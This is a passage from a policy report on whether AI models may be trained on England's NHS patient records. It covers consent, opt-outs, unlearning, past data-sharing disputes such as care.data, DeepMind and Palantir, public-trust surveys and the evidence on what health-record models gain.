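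A direction of February 2026 dealt with the GP data that Foresight had used. Gray (2026) explains in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, a paper for NHS England's board, that NHS England may share the data only with approved studies, and only for participants who explicitly agreed or who lack the capacity to decide and whom the law allows the study to include. Researchers outside those studies must work in a secure environment. The three studies applying were UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England. NHS England had audited their consent procedures and found them satisfactory. The official documents describe much narrower use than medConfidential (2026), which says the government can now reuse the GP data of every patient without a GP opt-out in whatever way Wes Streeting, then health secretary, wished.

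Foresight could not have used this route, because most of its 57 million patients had not agreed to join anything. But the group's wider point has some merit. NHS England calls the change "a new purpose" for data it already collects, and ministers made the change without asking patients in general. Doctors' representatives warned beforehand that this could damage trust, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The RCGP took a milder view once the direction appeared, saying in Pulse that it had long supported sharing GP records where patients had given specific consent.

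Even explicit consent can be too old to cover a new technology. UK Biobank's volunteers consented between 2006 and 2010, before general-purpose AI models were available to the public. NHS England's audit supports sending their GP records to the study, but it does not establish that they agreed to their records being used to train a commercial model.

GP practices are the controllers of their own records today, but *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), written by a trainee GP in London, describes a proposal to move control from clinicians to politicians. If that happened, practices would have less power to object than they had in 2025.

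### Whether a general model can have a specific purpose

Defenders of projects like Foresight often say that de-identified research needs no consent. That position depends on the records identifying nobody, the work being research for a permitted purpose, and the output revealing nothing about any individual. These conditions usually hold for a table of stroke rates, but each is harder to meet with a frontier model.

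The Court of Appeal supported the first assumption in 1999, when it ruled in the Source Informatics case that pharmacists did not break patients' confidence by giving a company anonymised prescription data. But Foresight's records contained complete dated histories, and medConfidential pointed out in its complaint that the maternity dates of a woman with three children would almost certainly single her out. Such records may be safe enough for approved researchers to use without consent, but the ruling on anonymised prescription data does not settle whether they are.

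The second assumption is harder to apply to a frontier developer. Training can be scientific research even if a company pays for it, but selling the finished model is not, and neither is a customer's use of it to write insurance letters. In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO said that developing a model and building an application on it are different purposes. A developer would need a justification for each, and the rule that favours research would cover only part of the work.

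It is also unclear how anyone could state a specific purpose for a general model. A health service could train the model only on events relevant to covid-19, but a general model is valuable because it learns how all conditions relate. The service could instead limit what users may ask the model to predict. Foresight's team took this approach when it evaluated the model on direct and indirect covid-19 outcomes, and a health service that hosts a model can enforce such a limit. Users would not have permission to predict dementia or depression, for example, even though the model could still do so.

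The use of records cannot be limited to particular questions if the model is sold to the public, because the developer does not know what customers will ask and the same weights are used for every answer. A company could honestly state a definite purpose, training a general-purpose model, and patients who read that could make an informed choice. But this purpose would protect them much less than "research on covid-19" because it does not limit how the model is used. Permission for research on one disease could not cover this training. The government would need either explicit consent or a new law that named this use, and an opt-out would matter more because the stated purpose offers so little protection.

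The last assumption, that the model reveals nothing about an individual, depends on how much the model memorizes. Earlier tests found little memorization in models trained on coded records, but much more in models trained on clinical notes. NHS England says the Foresight team hopes to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans, so a future version could be riskier than the one that caused the dispute.

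### What an opt-out can do after training

An opt-out works best before training, because a model cannot learn from a record it never processes. Even then, it may cover only part of a person's history. ZME Science reports that Foresight excluded people who had declined to share their GP records, but that this opt-out does not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. If Helen had opted out at her GP practice, the hospital's record of her stroke could still have entered the training data.

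ZME Science also says it is impossible to remove a record from a model like Foresight after training, but retraining without the record would do so. For a frontier model, the amount of retraining depends on when the records entered training. A developer can save a copy of the weights just before the records are introduced and restart from there. If the records came last, only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, which would take roughly 90,000 GPU-hours for a trillion-weight model by the earlier estimate. Doing this every three months would take 360,000 GPU-hours a year. If the records came early, nearly all of the training would have to be repeated.

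Models seem to memorize less of what they process early, so putting the records near the beginning of training would help protect patients from leaks, but putting them at the end would make it easier to honour withdrawals.

Machine unlearning methods try to remove a record's influence with less computation than full retraining. To guarantee removal, the developer can divide the patients into, say, 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. When Helen withdraws, only her group's model needs retraining, which takes a twentieth of the computation. This works if few people withdraw. But *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 60,000 people opted out of sharing NHS data in four months of 2026. That is about 500 a day, or 25 in each group, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models anyway.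 Each model would also learn from only about 64 of England's 1,285 patients with Takayasu arteritis.

Other methods adjust the finished weights. Typically the developer runs training in reverse on the withdrawn record, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while continuing ordinary training on other records to preserve the model's general ability. This is much cheaper, but has several problems:

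- The developer must keep Helen's record, or fetch it again, in order to make the model forget it.
- The method may go too far. If the model becomes unusually bad at predicting Helen's history, that is itself a sign that she was in the data and withdrew.
- Further training may bring the material back. Researchers have repeatedly recovered text that a language model seemed to have unlearned by fine-tuning it briefly on related material.
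- Nobody can easily confirm success for one person. In the Imperial canary test, the model's preference for the right marker was so slight that no one could have seen it disappear for a single patient.

Removing a whole dataset is more practical if the developer has planned for it. Suppose Foresight had learned from the GP data in a separate module, as in FlexOlmo's design. When the GPs' organisations objected, NHS England could have deleted that module and kept what the model had learned from hospital records. But the module would have had to train on GP data alone, so the model would have learned less about how a GP's prescription relates to a later hospital admission.

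If the developer had trained with a strong patient-level differential privacy guarantee, Helen's record would have had little effect on the model, so there would be little to remove when she withdrew. That should satisfy a patient who fears exposure, but not one who objects to helping a particular company, because her record would still have contributed to the product.

Patients should at least know when opting out will no longer have an effect. In June 2025, NHS England's advisers suggested that the leaflet for a study of former footballers should say when people could no longer opt out of the analysis, according to the minutes (NHS England, 2025). A developer could similarly publish a cut-off date for opting out of each training run, the date of the next run, and whether older versions of the model would remain in use.

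### The European opt-out

The European Health Data Space gives patients across the EU the right to opt out of research and other secondary uses of their records without giving a reason, and to reverse that choice later. Unlike either English opt-out, this right covers de-identified records as long as the person can still be identified in the dataset.

| | Type 1 objection | National Data Opt-out | European opt-out |
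|---|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Those held by the GP practice | Confidential information across health and care in England | Electronic health records available for secondary use in the EU |
| De-identified records | The practice does not send the patient's confidential record for research | Generally outside the opt-out | Covered while the person is identifiable in the dataset |
| Main exceptions | Legal requirements, although NHS England waived this for the covid-19 collection | Legal requirements, explicit consent and overriding public interest | National laws may let public bodies use the data for important public purposes |
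| Projects already under way | Data already sent usually stay | Data already shared usually stay | Continue under their existing permits |

Under the European rule, a project like Foresight would have had to exclude everyone who had opted out before its approval, unless national law made an exception. Those exceptions are for public bodies and organisations that carry out public tasks, so a company training a commercial frontier model would be unlikely to qualify. Because the regulation expressly permits AI training, a developer would not have to present a general model as a study of one disease.

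The European opt-out is no stronger than the English ones once a project has approval. A permit can last up to ten years, and if a patient objects the day after a health authority grants it, her records stay in that project's data. The regulation does not require a developer to retrain a finished model without them.

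## Lawful use and public trust: what earlier data-sharing deals show

Some large health data projects had a clear legal basis but collapsed because patients and doctors objected. Others broke the law or did not properly inform patients, yet continued for years. A government that wants to train a frontier model on patients' records therefore has to consider public trust as well as the rules on consent and confidentiality.

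### What legitimacy means

A use of patient records is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the decision to allow it, even if they would have decided differently. This is separate from whether the law allows the use, whether a particular patient has agreed to it, and whether most people like the idea.

Doctors in England must report measles cases to public health officials, whether or not the patient agrees. Few people would call this illegitimate, because everyone benefits from controlling outbreaks and officials use the reports for little else. Popular support is not enough to make a use of health records legitimate. Most voters might be happy to let insurers see the records of people with a rare disease if it lowered everyone else's premiums, and Parliament could make this lawful, but the patients would have no reason to accept it. Even consent can be inadequate,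 because a patient might sign a hospital admission form that mentions "research partners" without realising that one of them is an advertising company.

In 2015 Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods argued that care.data, an NHS plan to collect GP records, had legal authority but no "social licence", meaning the informal permission that the public gives an institution. They tied this licence to serving the public good, giving something back to the people who contribute, and not exploiting them. Official advisers put more weight on openness. England's National Data Guardian (2026), a statutory adviser on health data with no power to enforce anything, applies a "no surprises" principle, under which patients should know who can see their information and why. Together with the existing opt-outs and the regulators' role, these proposals suggest five parts of legitimacy:

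- **Openness:** patients can find out what the health service will share, with whom and why, before it happens.
- **Public benefit:** there is evidence that the use improves health or services.
- **Limits on who gains:** a company cannot profit out of proportion to what it contributes, or reuse the data for something else.
- **A real way to refuse:** saying no is easy, and the refusal takes effect.
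- **Accountability:** someone outside the project can investigate it, and a failure has consequences.

Strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. For example, people cannot opt out of measles reporting, but its benefit is large and nobody profits from it.

### Five deals and how they ended

| Deal | Records and recipient | Purpose | What patients heard beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
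| care.data, 2013 to 2016 | Coded GP records from all of England, for the NHS's data centre | Planning and research | A leaflet that did not name the project | The government closed it before the national collection began |
| Royal Free and DeepMind, from 2015 | Identifiable records of 1.6 million London hospital patients, for a company owned by Google | An alert app for kidney injury | Almost nothing | The regulator found a breach of the law, and the app stayed in use |
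| University of Chicago and Google, from 2017 | Hospital records from 2010 to 2016, without names but with dates and doctors' notes | Training AI to predict events such as deaths and readmissions | A general privacy notice | The courts dismissed a patient's claim |
| Project Nightingale, made public in 2019 | Named records of tens of millions of patients of Ascension, a US hospital group, for Google | Data storage and software for doctors, some of it using AI | Nothing | Federal officials opened an inquiry, and the partnership continued |
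| GP data collection, 2021 | Coded GP records from all of England, for NHS Digital, then the NHS's data body | Planning and research | Mainly online notices, with six weeks to object | The government postponed it indefinitely |

Only the Chicago deal was mainly for training AI. The two English collections were for statistical analysis, the Royal Free app was for care, and Nightingale combined care with AI development. The disputes still matter for AI training because most objections concerned who received the records and what patients knew.

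### Learning about it from a newspaper

In January 2014 NHS England sent households a leaflet about care.data, but it contained no opt-out form. In a BBC poll a few weeks later, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had earlier supplied the hospital records of 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. Those records were not part of care.data, but the leaflet had not prepared the public for the possibility that companies might use NHS data. NHS England paused the project that February.

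The Royal Free's patients learned from New Scientist in April 2016 how much of their data DeepMind had received. The app, Streams, warned doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, by applying a standard NHS formula to blood tests, without using AI. The transfer covered five years of records for all the trust's patients, which could include HIV diagnoses, overdoses and abortions. The trust argued that the app needed everyone's data because any patient might develop kidney injury, and that patients implicitly agree to the use of their records for their own care. The ICO rejected this argument in July 2017. DeepMind had used the records to test the app before any doctor relied on it, and the ICO found that patients would not reasonably have expected that.

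Patients learned of Project Nightingale from a Wall Street Journal exposé in November 2019. Google employees could see patients' names and dates of birth, and Ascension had told neither patients nor their doctors, though it could have explained the arrangement in a letter. The secrecy was probably lawful, because US privacy law lets a hospital pass records to a contractor that helps run its services, as long as the contractor signs an agreement to protect them.

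Although some patients object to Google holding their records under any terms, openness would have given the hospitals a chance to hear objections before the records moved. The same applies to Foresight, the national health-record model, whose training GPs' representatives first learned about from a press release.

### What the companies received

DeepMind's agreement forbade it to combine the hospital's data with Google accounts. In 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team, and critics said this broke the spirit of DeepMind's promise to keep patient records separate from its parent company. The contract still applied, but the change shows that a limit on one company can weaken when its owner reorganises it. Google later retired the Streams app.

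Streams did bring some benefit. An evaluation published in 2019 found that missed cases of kidney injury fell from about 12% to 3%, although patients' kidney recovery did not clearly improve. This evidence was published four years after the records were transferred, and patients had no say in whether the benefit justified the transfer.

In Chicago, the university received a licence to use the resulting models for its own research. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, argued that this amounted to selling his records, which the hospital's privacy notice had promised not to do without permission. Google had agreed not to identify anyone. Dinerstein pointed out that it also held location data from his phone and could have matched this with the dates of his hospital stays, though nobody showed that it had.

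Google could build a hospital product from the Chicago records. A frontier developer would gain more than any of these companies did, because it could use what it learned from a national dataset in every product it sold.

### Refusals that did not work

For around two years, the NHS's data centre did not act on about 700,000 people's objections to care.data. Officials had realised that the objection, as designed, could also have blocked information needed for those patients' own care. An opt-out therefore needs computer systems that can carry it out, as well as a form.

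The 2021 collection is the best-measured case. NHS Digital announced it on 12 May and gave patients until 23 June to object. On 4 June the Royal College of General Practitioners asked ministers to delay it so that patients could learn about it, and four days later ministers agreed to wait two months, according to a blog in The BMJ (2021). Patients kept opting out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, which raised the total from 2.77% to 4.97% of people registered with a GP. The rate more than doubled among people in their forties. In July ministers abandoned the start date and promised that patients who opted out later could have their data deleted.

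Many of these people may have used the wrong form. A Type 1 objection would have kept their GP records out of the collection, but medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026) says that NHS England clearly signposted only the National Data Opt-out. Type 1 objections rose only from 2.59% to 3.3% of patients. medConfidential campaigns for patients' right to refuse, so its account of the signposting is partisan, but the two opt-out rates did move very differently.

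The 2021 plan prompted far more opt-outs than any deal with a technology company, although no such company was involved. A broad collection with a short deadline seems to have been enough to make people opt out.

### Nobody to pay

The ICO required the Royal Free to sign an undertaking to improve its practices, but did not fine it. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The Court of Appeal ended the case in December 2024. A claim of this kind requires everyone in the group to have the same interest, so the court could consider only facts that were true of every member. Some members' records contained little more than a brief, unremarkable visit, which was not enough to support a claim by the whole group.

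Dinerstein's lawsuit also failed. A US appeals court ruled in July 2023 that he could not sue because he had not shown that the sharing had harmed him.

If a model leaked patient records, a group claim would probably fail in the same way as Prismall's, because extraction would expose different facts about different patients. An individual would also struggle to prove harm, since most people in the training data would never learn whether anyone had extracted their records. A government that wants real accountability would have to write penalties and compensation into the contract instead of leaving patients to the courts.

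### The Federated Data Platform

In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir, a US data company known for its work with armies and intelligence agencies, to supply the Federated Data Platform. The platform connects data that NHS organisations hold in separate systems, so that a hospital can, for instance, match waiting patients to free operating theatres. Its purpose is to support care and the running of services, not to train AI models. The contract began in March 2024 and could last seven years and cost up to £330 million, but NHS England could leave after three years. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) lists objections to the deal, including concerns about the fairness of the procurement, Palantir's values, the difficulty of switching supplier and the strength of the evidence for benefits.

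Three months before it signed the contract for its Federated Data Platform, NHS England received a warning about public trust from the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne. In *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023), she acknowledged the public's concerns and reminded those running the programme of earlier failures.

The main dispute of 2026 was over who could see patients' names. Before an organisation handles sensitive data on a large scale, it must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out who will have access and what could go wrong. Byrne and the ICO reviewed the assessment for the part of the platform where NHS England receives national data. Under that assessment, only NHS staff would see identifiable information there. After the press reported otherwise, the National Data Guardian said on 3 June that she had not known outside contractors had access.

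In a written answer online by 13 June, Merron told Parliament that the published assessments covered suppliers' access. But by 18 June another health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, had told MPs that she was "very sorry", according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). She described the problem as a documentation error that had not affected the safeguards.

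NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* reports that three Palantir engineers had administrative access and a further 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access to particular projects. All of them could see identifiable records if a technical task required it, though NHS England says they do not do so routinely. NHS England audits their activity every month and reviews administrators' access every three months.

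The admission drew wider attention when Byrne updated her statement on 28 July. The headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, goes further than the evidence, because NHS England's website had said that authorised suppliers could have access. But the independent reviewers relied on the assessment, which was wrong. Byrne also said she could not verify whether the engineers needed the access. Thirty-six engineers is a small number for a national system, and a plan that had mentioned them from the start would probably have caused little trouble.

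Patients could not easily refuse the use of their data. In June Byrne explained that the National Data Opt-out did not apply because the NHS used the platform only to support care. In July she removed that explanation as outside the scope of the statement and possibly confusing. Some people instead used their general right under data protection law to object to certain uses of personal data, and 44,000 had filed objections by the end of September, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). An organisation can reject such an objection if it has compelling grounds.

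The evidence of benefit was also disputed. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reported NHS figures showing that one hospital tool had cut delays by up to 28%, whereas earlier findings had shown no improvement. In November, *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Guardian report that 29 hospital trusts listed as beneficiaries said they did not use the platform. Both reports could be true, since a tool may work well in some hospitals while officials overstate how many have it.

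### The decision on the contract

In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged the government to leave the contract at the three-year point. A second committee of MPs recommended ending it. In October the National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) asked ministers to give trust substantial weight when choosing suppliers and to publish clear evidence of benefits and limitations. The Guardian did not recommend keeping or ending the contract.

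On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue for two more years. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, the government will start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027, which is expected to take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. In *WIN* (2026), Good Law Project, which had campaigned against the company, welcomed the end date of March 2029. In *Palantir* (2026), the Doctors' Association UK called the decision a missed opportunity. Palantir welcomed the decision.

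An independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, will deliver its final report in 2029. The government should have almost finished choosing the next supplier by then, so it will rely on NHS England's own figures unless the reviewers publish interim findings.

The NHS needs more than two years to replace a software supplier, even with MPs, doctors and campaigners pressing for a quick exit. It would be harder to end its dependence on a company that had trained a model on patients' records and held the weights, because changing supplier would not take back what the model had learned.

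### How many people have opted out

| Date | Share of patients with a national opt-out | Context |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 2.2% | Final months of care.data |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | Nearly three weeks after the announcement of the GP collection |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | After the first deadline to object |
| November 2021 | 5.39% | After the postponement |
| November 2024 | 5.40% | A year after the Palantir contract |
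| End of May 2026 | 5.62% | During the dispute over the platform |

The 2016 figure is for the national opt-out's predecessor. The increase of 2021 has lasted, even though ministers withdrew the plan that caused it.

Frith wrote to MPs in August that mistrust of Palantir could make patients less willing to share their data, and they published his letter on 2 September. Stanciuc reported that Frith also counted about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023, compared with the 60,000 this year. He compared both with 2021, when he said the opt-out rate rose from below 1% to above 5%, but Tazare and colleagues' figures show that the rate was already 2.77% before most of the increase. Frith's broader point still holds, because the 2021 plan produced more than twenty times as many opt-outs in one month as the Palantir dispute did in four. But the comparison may understate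 the anger at Palantir, because the opt-out does not cover the platform and so people who object to Palantir have less reason to use it.

Official counts also miss people who think they have opted out. In May 2026, 27% of respondents to a UK-wide survey believed they had opted out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. The official rate was 5.62%. The national opt-out exists only in England, and some respondents may have meant a Type 1 objection, but these differences cannot explain most of the gap. If a government trained a model on everyone who had not formally opted out, about one adult in five might later discover that they had never opted out.

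### What the public says about AI and companies

Between 14 and 18 May 2026, the same survey asked 1,279 people aged 16 and over about their support for different uses of patient data and different NHS partners. It is run by Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that studies and explains the use of health records. The organisation also cites research that found much higher figures for people's willingness to share their own data. The table also includes a 2019 YouGov poll, described in Pulse's *Over half of UK public do not trust international tech companies*.

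| Survey | What people responded to | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding Patient Data, 1,279 adults, 2026 | Support for using patient data, by purpose | Research 45%, planning services 43%, developing AI and digital tools 35% |
| Understanding Patient Data, same survey | Support for the NHS working with outside organisations | Research organisations 47%, drug companies 42%, technology companies 35% |
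| Research cited by Understanding Patient Data | Willingness to share data for research, by who conducts it | NHS 94%, universities 85%, drug or medical technology companies 68% |
| Pulse, 2,081 adults, 2019 | Analysis of anonymous NHS data | 76% supported it by medical researchers; 57% thought multinational technology companies could not keep the data confidential |

Support falls in every survey when a company is involved, by between about 5 and 26 percentage points. The level of support depends heavily on how the question is worded. Being willing to share data for research is a weaker commitment than supporting a particular partnership, and many respondents to the 2026 survey may have had no opinion. Sensyne Health, a British company that analysed NHS data, commissioned the 2019 poll and stood to gain from distrust of its foreign competitors.

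People are more favourable to sharing their health data when the NHS benefits. THIIS's *Health Foundation reveals 57 per cent of the public would share* reports that 57% would share personal health data for AI in the NHS. A frontier model trained by a company combines the purpose and the partner that attract the least support, but the 2026 survey asked about AI tools and technology companies separately, so its two figures of 35% do not measure support for a company training its own AI on people's records. That support could well be lower than 35%.

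In the 2026 survey, 89% of respondents were comfortable with some use of their own data, but 49% said it depended on the situation. Among those who said they had opted out, 42% supported using data for digital tools, which was above average. This suggests that opting out may reflect a wish for control as much as opposition to research.

Stated intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. A third of respondents remembered news about Palantir, and 41% of those, or about 13% of all adults, said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. Yet the 60,000 new opt-outs were about 0.1% of the population. Puzzlingly, a month after the UK Biobank sale listings, 43% of those who remembered stories about the charity said the coverage had made them more supportive of using patient data, and only 24% said it had not. Some respondents were probably expressing their general view of medical research.

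Small panels of citizens hear from experts and discuss the subject at length, so their answers are more considered but come from fewer people. Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made* describes 47 people who met online four times over three weeks to consider who should decide on access to data for AI research. They compared individual choice, collective decisions and delegation to somebody acting for them, and often favoured a combination. This supports having both an opt-out and a public body that can reject a project.

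*Let's talk AI* describes another British dialogue, in which participants discussed training models inside secure environments. The existing safeguards reassured them about their own privacy, but they still feared that someone would misuse the data or the AI. They wanted AI to remain a tool and not a decision-maker. According to DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026), participants also kept drifting from models trained on sensitive data to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Organisers saw this as a distraction, but chatbots would be the right comparison for a frontier model.

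Understanding Patient Data's *State of the Nation Report* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 7,100 people in which 61% knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data. The report also found that stories about failures and misuse reach audiences 110 times larger than stories about benefits. Informing people does not always win their support. medConfidential cites polls in which the share who would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules rose from about 40% in 2014 to nearly 50% in 2025.

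### The cost of refusal and delay

Researchers argue that abandoning data projects also harms people, although those people cannot be identified. UK Biobank's *NHS Digital GP Dataset*, a joint statement by research organisations, credits linked health data with helping the NHS identify people at high risk from covid-19, monitor vaccine safety and find that dexamethasone saves lives. It argues that patients with cancer, heart disease and mental illness deserve the same benefits. If a model trained on national records could detect cancers earlier, delaying it by two years would mean later diagnoses during that time.

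This is a serious argument, but some examples support it better than others. Tracking vaccine safety did need data on nearly everyone. The dexamethasone finding came from a trial that patients, or people acting for them, had agreed to join, so it does not show that research must proceed without consent.

Opt-outs may also leave data that no longer represent the population. Health Data Research UK said in 2021 that everyone should be represented and hoped to keep opt-outs to a minimum. Tazare and colleagues tested the effect of opt-outs on a hypothetical study of ten million adults, designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With complete data, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random and to 71% if 20% did, so the loss is small at the present opt-out rate.

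Bias is harder to dismiss because people do not opt out at random. By June 2021 the opt-out rate was 5.5% among women and 4.4% among men. It ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to how poor an area was. Suppose 5% of healthy people opt out, but 10% of those with anxiety, a rare cancer or both. Even if the two conditions are unrelated, the remaining records will make the odds of the cancer look about 6% higher in people with anxiety. In a database of ten million people, a false link of that size would easily be statistically significant.

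medConfidential replies that the harm is always hypothetical. It points out that the cancer registry's managers predicted disaster from opt-outs and that none followed, and that researchers who used the pandemic GP data, which left out people with Type 1 objections, reported no damage. This is reasonable evidence that opt-outs have not ruined research. It is weaker evidence that they have caused no errors, because the records needed to detect an error are the ones that researchers cannot see. Tazare and colleagues give the same reason for being unable to measure the effect.

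Losing the 5.6% of patients who opt out on average would matter little for a model that learns general patterns. It could matter more for rare diseases, since at that rate about 72 of England's 1,285 patients with Takayasu arteritis would be missing. A developer could check the model's predictions on volunteers from groups with high opt-out rates, which would be far less drastic than overriding everyone's refusal.

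The history of GP data also suggests that delay and refusal result partly from moving too fast. In 2020, during an emergency that everyone understood, the NHS collected GP records for covid-19 purposes only, and medConfidential reports that national opt-outs fell slightly. A year later, NHS Digital sought similar records for general planning and research, and opt-outs almost doubled in a month. The comparison is imperfect because the emergency explains some of the difference. But care.data and the 2021 collection both ended without producing a dataset, so a slower, more specific request is unlikely to have done worse.

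## Whether frontier models need the records, and who would benefit

Delaying a model harms patients only if the model would have improved their care. Even then, a government has good reason to wait if a safer project could bring the same improvement. Training on national records therefore has to meet two conditions. The first is public benefit, meaning a real improvement in health or health services, beyond the developer's profit. The second is necessity, meaning that no safer route would achieve that improvement.

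Suppose a hospital wants to know which stroke patients are likely to return within a month. If a small model that never leaves the hospital predicts this as well as a frontier model trained on everyone's records, the hospital can get the benefit without the frontier training. If the frontier model does slightly better, the government has to decide whether the difference justifies the extra risk.

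### How much records have improved medical models

The strongest evidence comes from Comet, the American health-record model. Waxler and colleagues trained it in three sizes, and nearly every kind of prediction improved with size. They also tested whether it could predict 18 diagnoses, mostly liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diseases. For most of them, the largest version estimated a risk of at least 10% for more than half of the affected patients before the appointment at which they were diagnosed. Some doctors may already have suspected the disease and ordered tests, which would have made the prediction easier.

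*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.3 billion weights, the successor to an earlier billion-weight model. It was trained on the records of 172 million patients, including children for the first time. The table compares the two models on adult patients.

| Prediction | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, AUC | 0.772 | 0.799 |
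| Length of hospital stay, average error | 2.85 days | 2.77 days |
| Blood sugar and cholesterol after a change of medicine | Baseline | Error 18% to 46% smaller |
| First diagnosis of six diseases within two years, AUC | Baseline | Between 1.7% lower and 1.9% higher |

Both general models beat a model built only to predict readmission, which scored 0.719. But the new model, which took more than twice as much computation to train, was hardly better than the earlier one at predicting new diseases. Its largest gains were in laboratory values, which it sorts into 30 bands instead of ten. Nagarathnam and colleagues could not separate the effect of this extra detail from that of size. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) also found that the best model size depended on the task. Better use of existing records may therefore help as much as more records or a larger model.

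The new model also needed fewer passes over its training data, about 2.6 compared with about eleven for Comet. Since repetition increases memorization, this should reduce the risk to each patient, although the model's greater size could offset some of the reduction.

Delphi-2M, a much smaller model that Shmatko, Jung and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, has about two million weights and was trained on data from some 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models built for one disease each. The team then tested it, without any changes, on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark.

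All these studies tested predictions on past records, and none shows that patients lived longer or recovered faster because a doctor saw the prediction. Such benefits can't be assumed, because the Streams app at the Royal Free reduced missed cases of kidney injury without clearly improving recovery. Nagarathnam and colleagues say more work is needed before hospitals could use their model routinely, including tests on future patients and checks that its risk estimates are accurate in each hospital. Foresight, the English national model, has no published results.

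### Whether a frontier model would gain too

Unlike Comet and its successor, a frontier model has already learned a great deal of medicine from textbooks, research papers and websites, including that high blood pressure leads to strokes. It may therefore learn less from records.

The closest direct test is small. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used hospital notes from 702 admissions in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston dataset, to fine-tune an open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They cut each patient's notes at a random point. Another AI model used the notes before the cut to write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator, and then found the answers in the later notes. The team trained the open-weight model on 6,400 of these questions and tested it on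 500 others.

Fine-tuning raised the open model's AUC from 0.699 to 0.799. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that the team used without further training, scored 0.795. The 0.004 gap is too small to matter, since chance alone could shift either score by about 0.05 with 500 questions. The uncertainty is even larger because the questions came from only about 50 admissions.

Supporters of training on records can point to the large gain for the open model. Li and colleagues also improved a smaller model's diagnoses by fine-tuning it on Yale's notes. Critics can answer that a stronger general model matched the fine-tuned one without this training, and that developers have released stronger models since GPT-5. Records may mainly help weaker models catch up, which would explain both results. But GPT-5 might improve by a similar amount if fine-tuned on the same notes, which the study did not test.

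The open model's AUC rose by 0.1 after training on fewer than 700 admissions, which a hospital could collect from patients who had agreed. The study therefore does not support the idea that a frontier model needs the records of 57 million people. However, its questions covered common hospital events and not rare diseases, for which a national dataset would be most useful.

No published study seems to have measured what national records add to a frontier model. Developers have not had such records, so the lack of evidence does not show that the gain would be small. Before making any deal, a health service could fine-tune an open model on increasingly large samples of records in its secure environment, then compare it with the original model and a stronger general one on patients left out of the training. There would be little reason to use everyone's records if the gain levelled off after,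 say, 100,000 patients, and little reason to train on records at all if the stronger model did just as well without them.

### Safer routes and what each gives up

A health service can test a frontier model on real patients' records without training it on them. The result is a table of scores, which an output checker can read. Nicola Blackwood, who chairs the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June that the service's planned roles include testing AI and supporting its regulatory approval (*Innovation in the NHS*, hearing transcript, 2026). Testing can reveal that a model misreads British drug names or underestimates risks in an ethnic group, but the developer would have to fix the fault without the patients' records. The developer would also have to let the model run somewhere the records could safely go.

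An AI assistant can use a patient's record during care without being trained on it. Suppose Helen Marsh asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for her hip. If the assistant can read her prescriptions and sees a blood thinner, it can combine that with published medical knowledge to warn her about bleeding. The company running the assistant still receives an identifiable record, so it must protect or delete what it stores. The assistant also cannot learn from her record alone what usually happened to thousands of similar patients.

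A health-record model could fill that gap. The assistant could send Helen's coded history to a model that the health service hosts, receive an estimate of her risk of another stroke, and explain it to her doctor in ordinary language. Nobody has shown that this combination works well in practice, but it would not require training the frontier model on patient records.

Keeping a narrow model in the health service is the route with the best evidence of useful predictions, from Comet and its successor. But the service would not have a single model that could both predict and converse, and the public could not use the narrow model directly. The service would also have to pay for computers and staff, although a model with a few billion weights costs far less to run than a frontier model.

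**Training on volunteers.** Blackwood, who also chairs Genomics England, told the Lords committee that more than 90% of the rare disease and cancer patients it asks agree to research use of their data. She said the rate was similarly high among parents of healthy newborns. The AI company InstaDeep has already used this route, working with Genomics England on a model of genetic sequences. But these families agreed to genetic research after a proper discussion, and many of the patients had spent years looking for a diagnosis. Fewer people might agree to let a company train a chatbot on their records.

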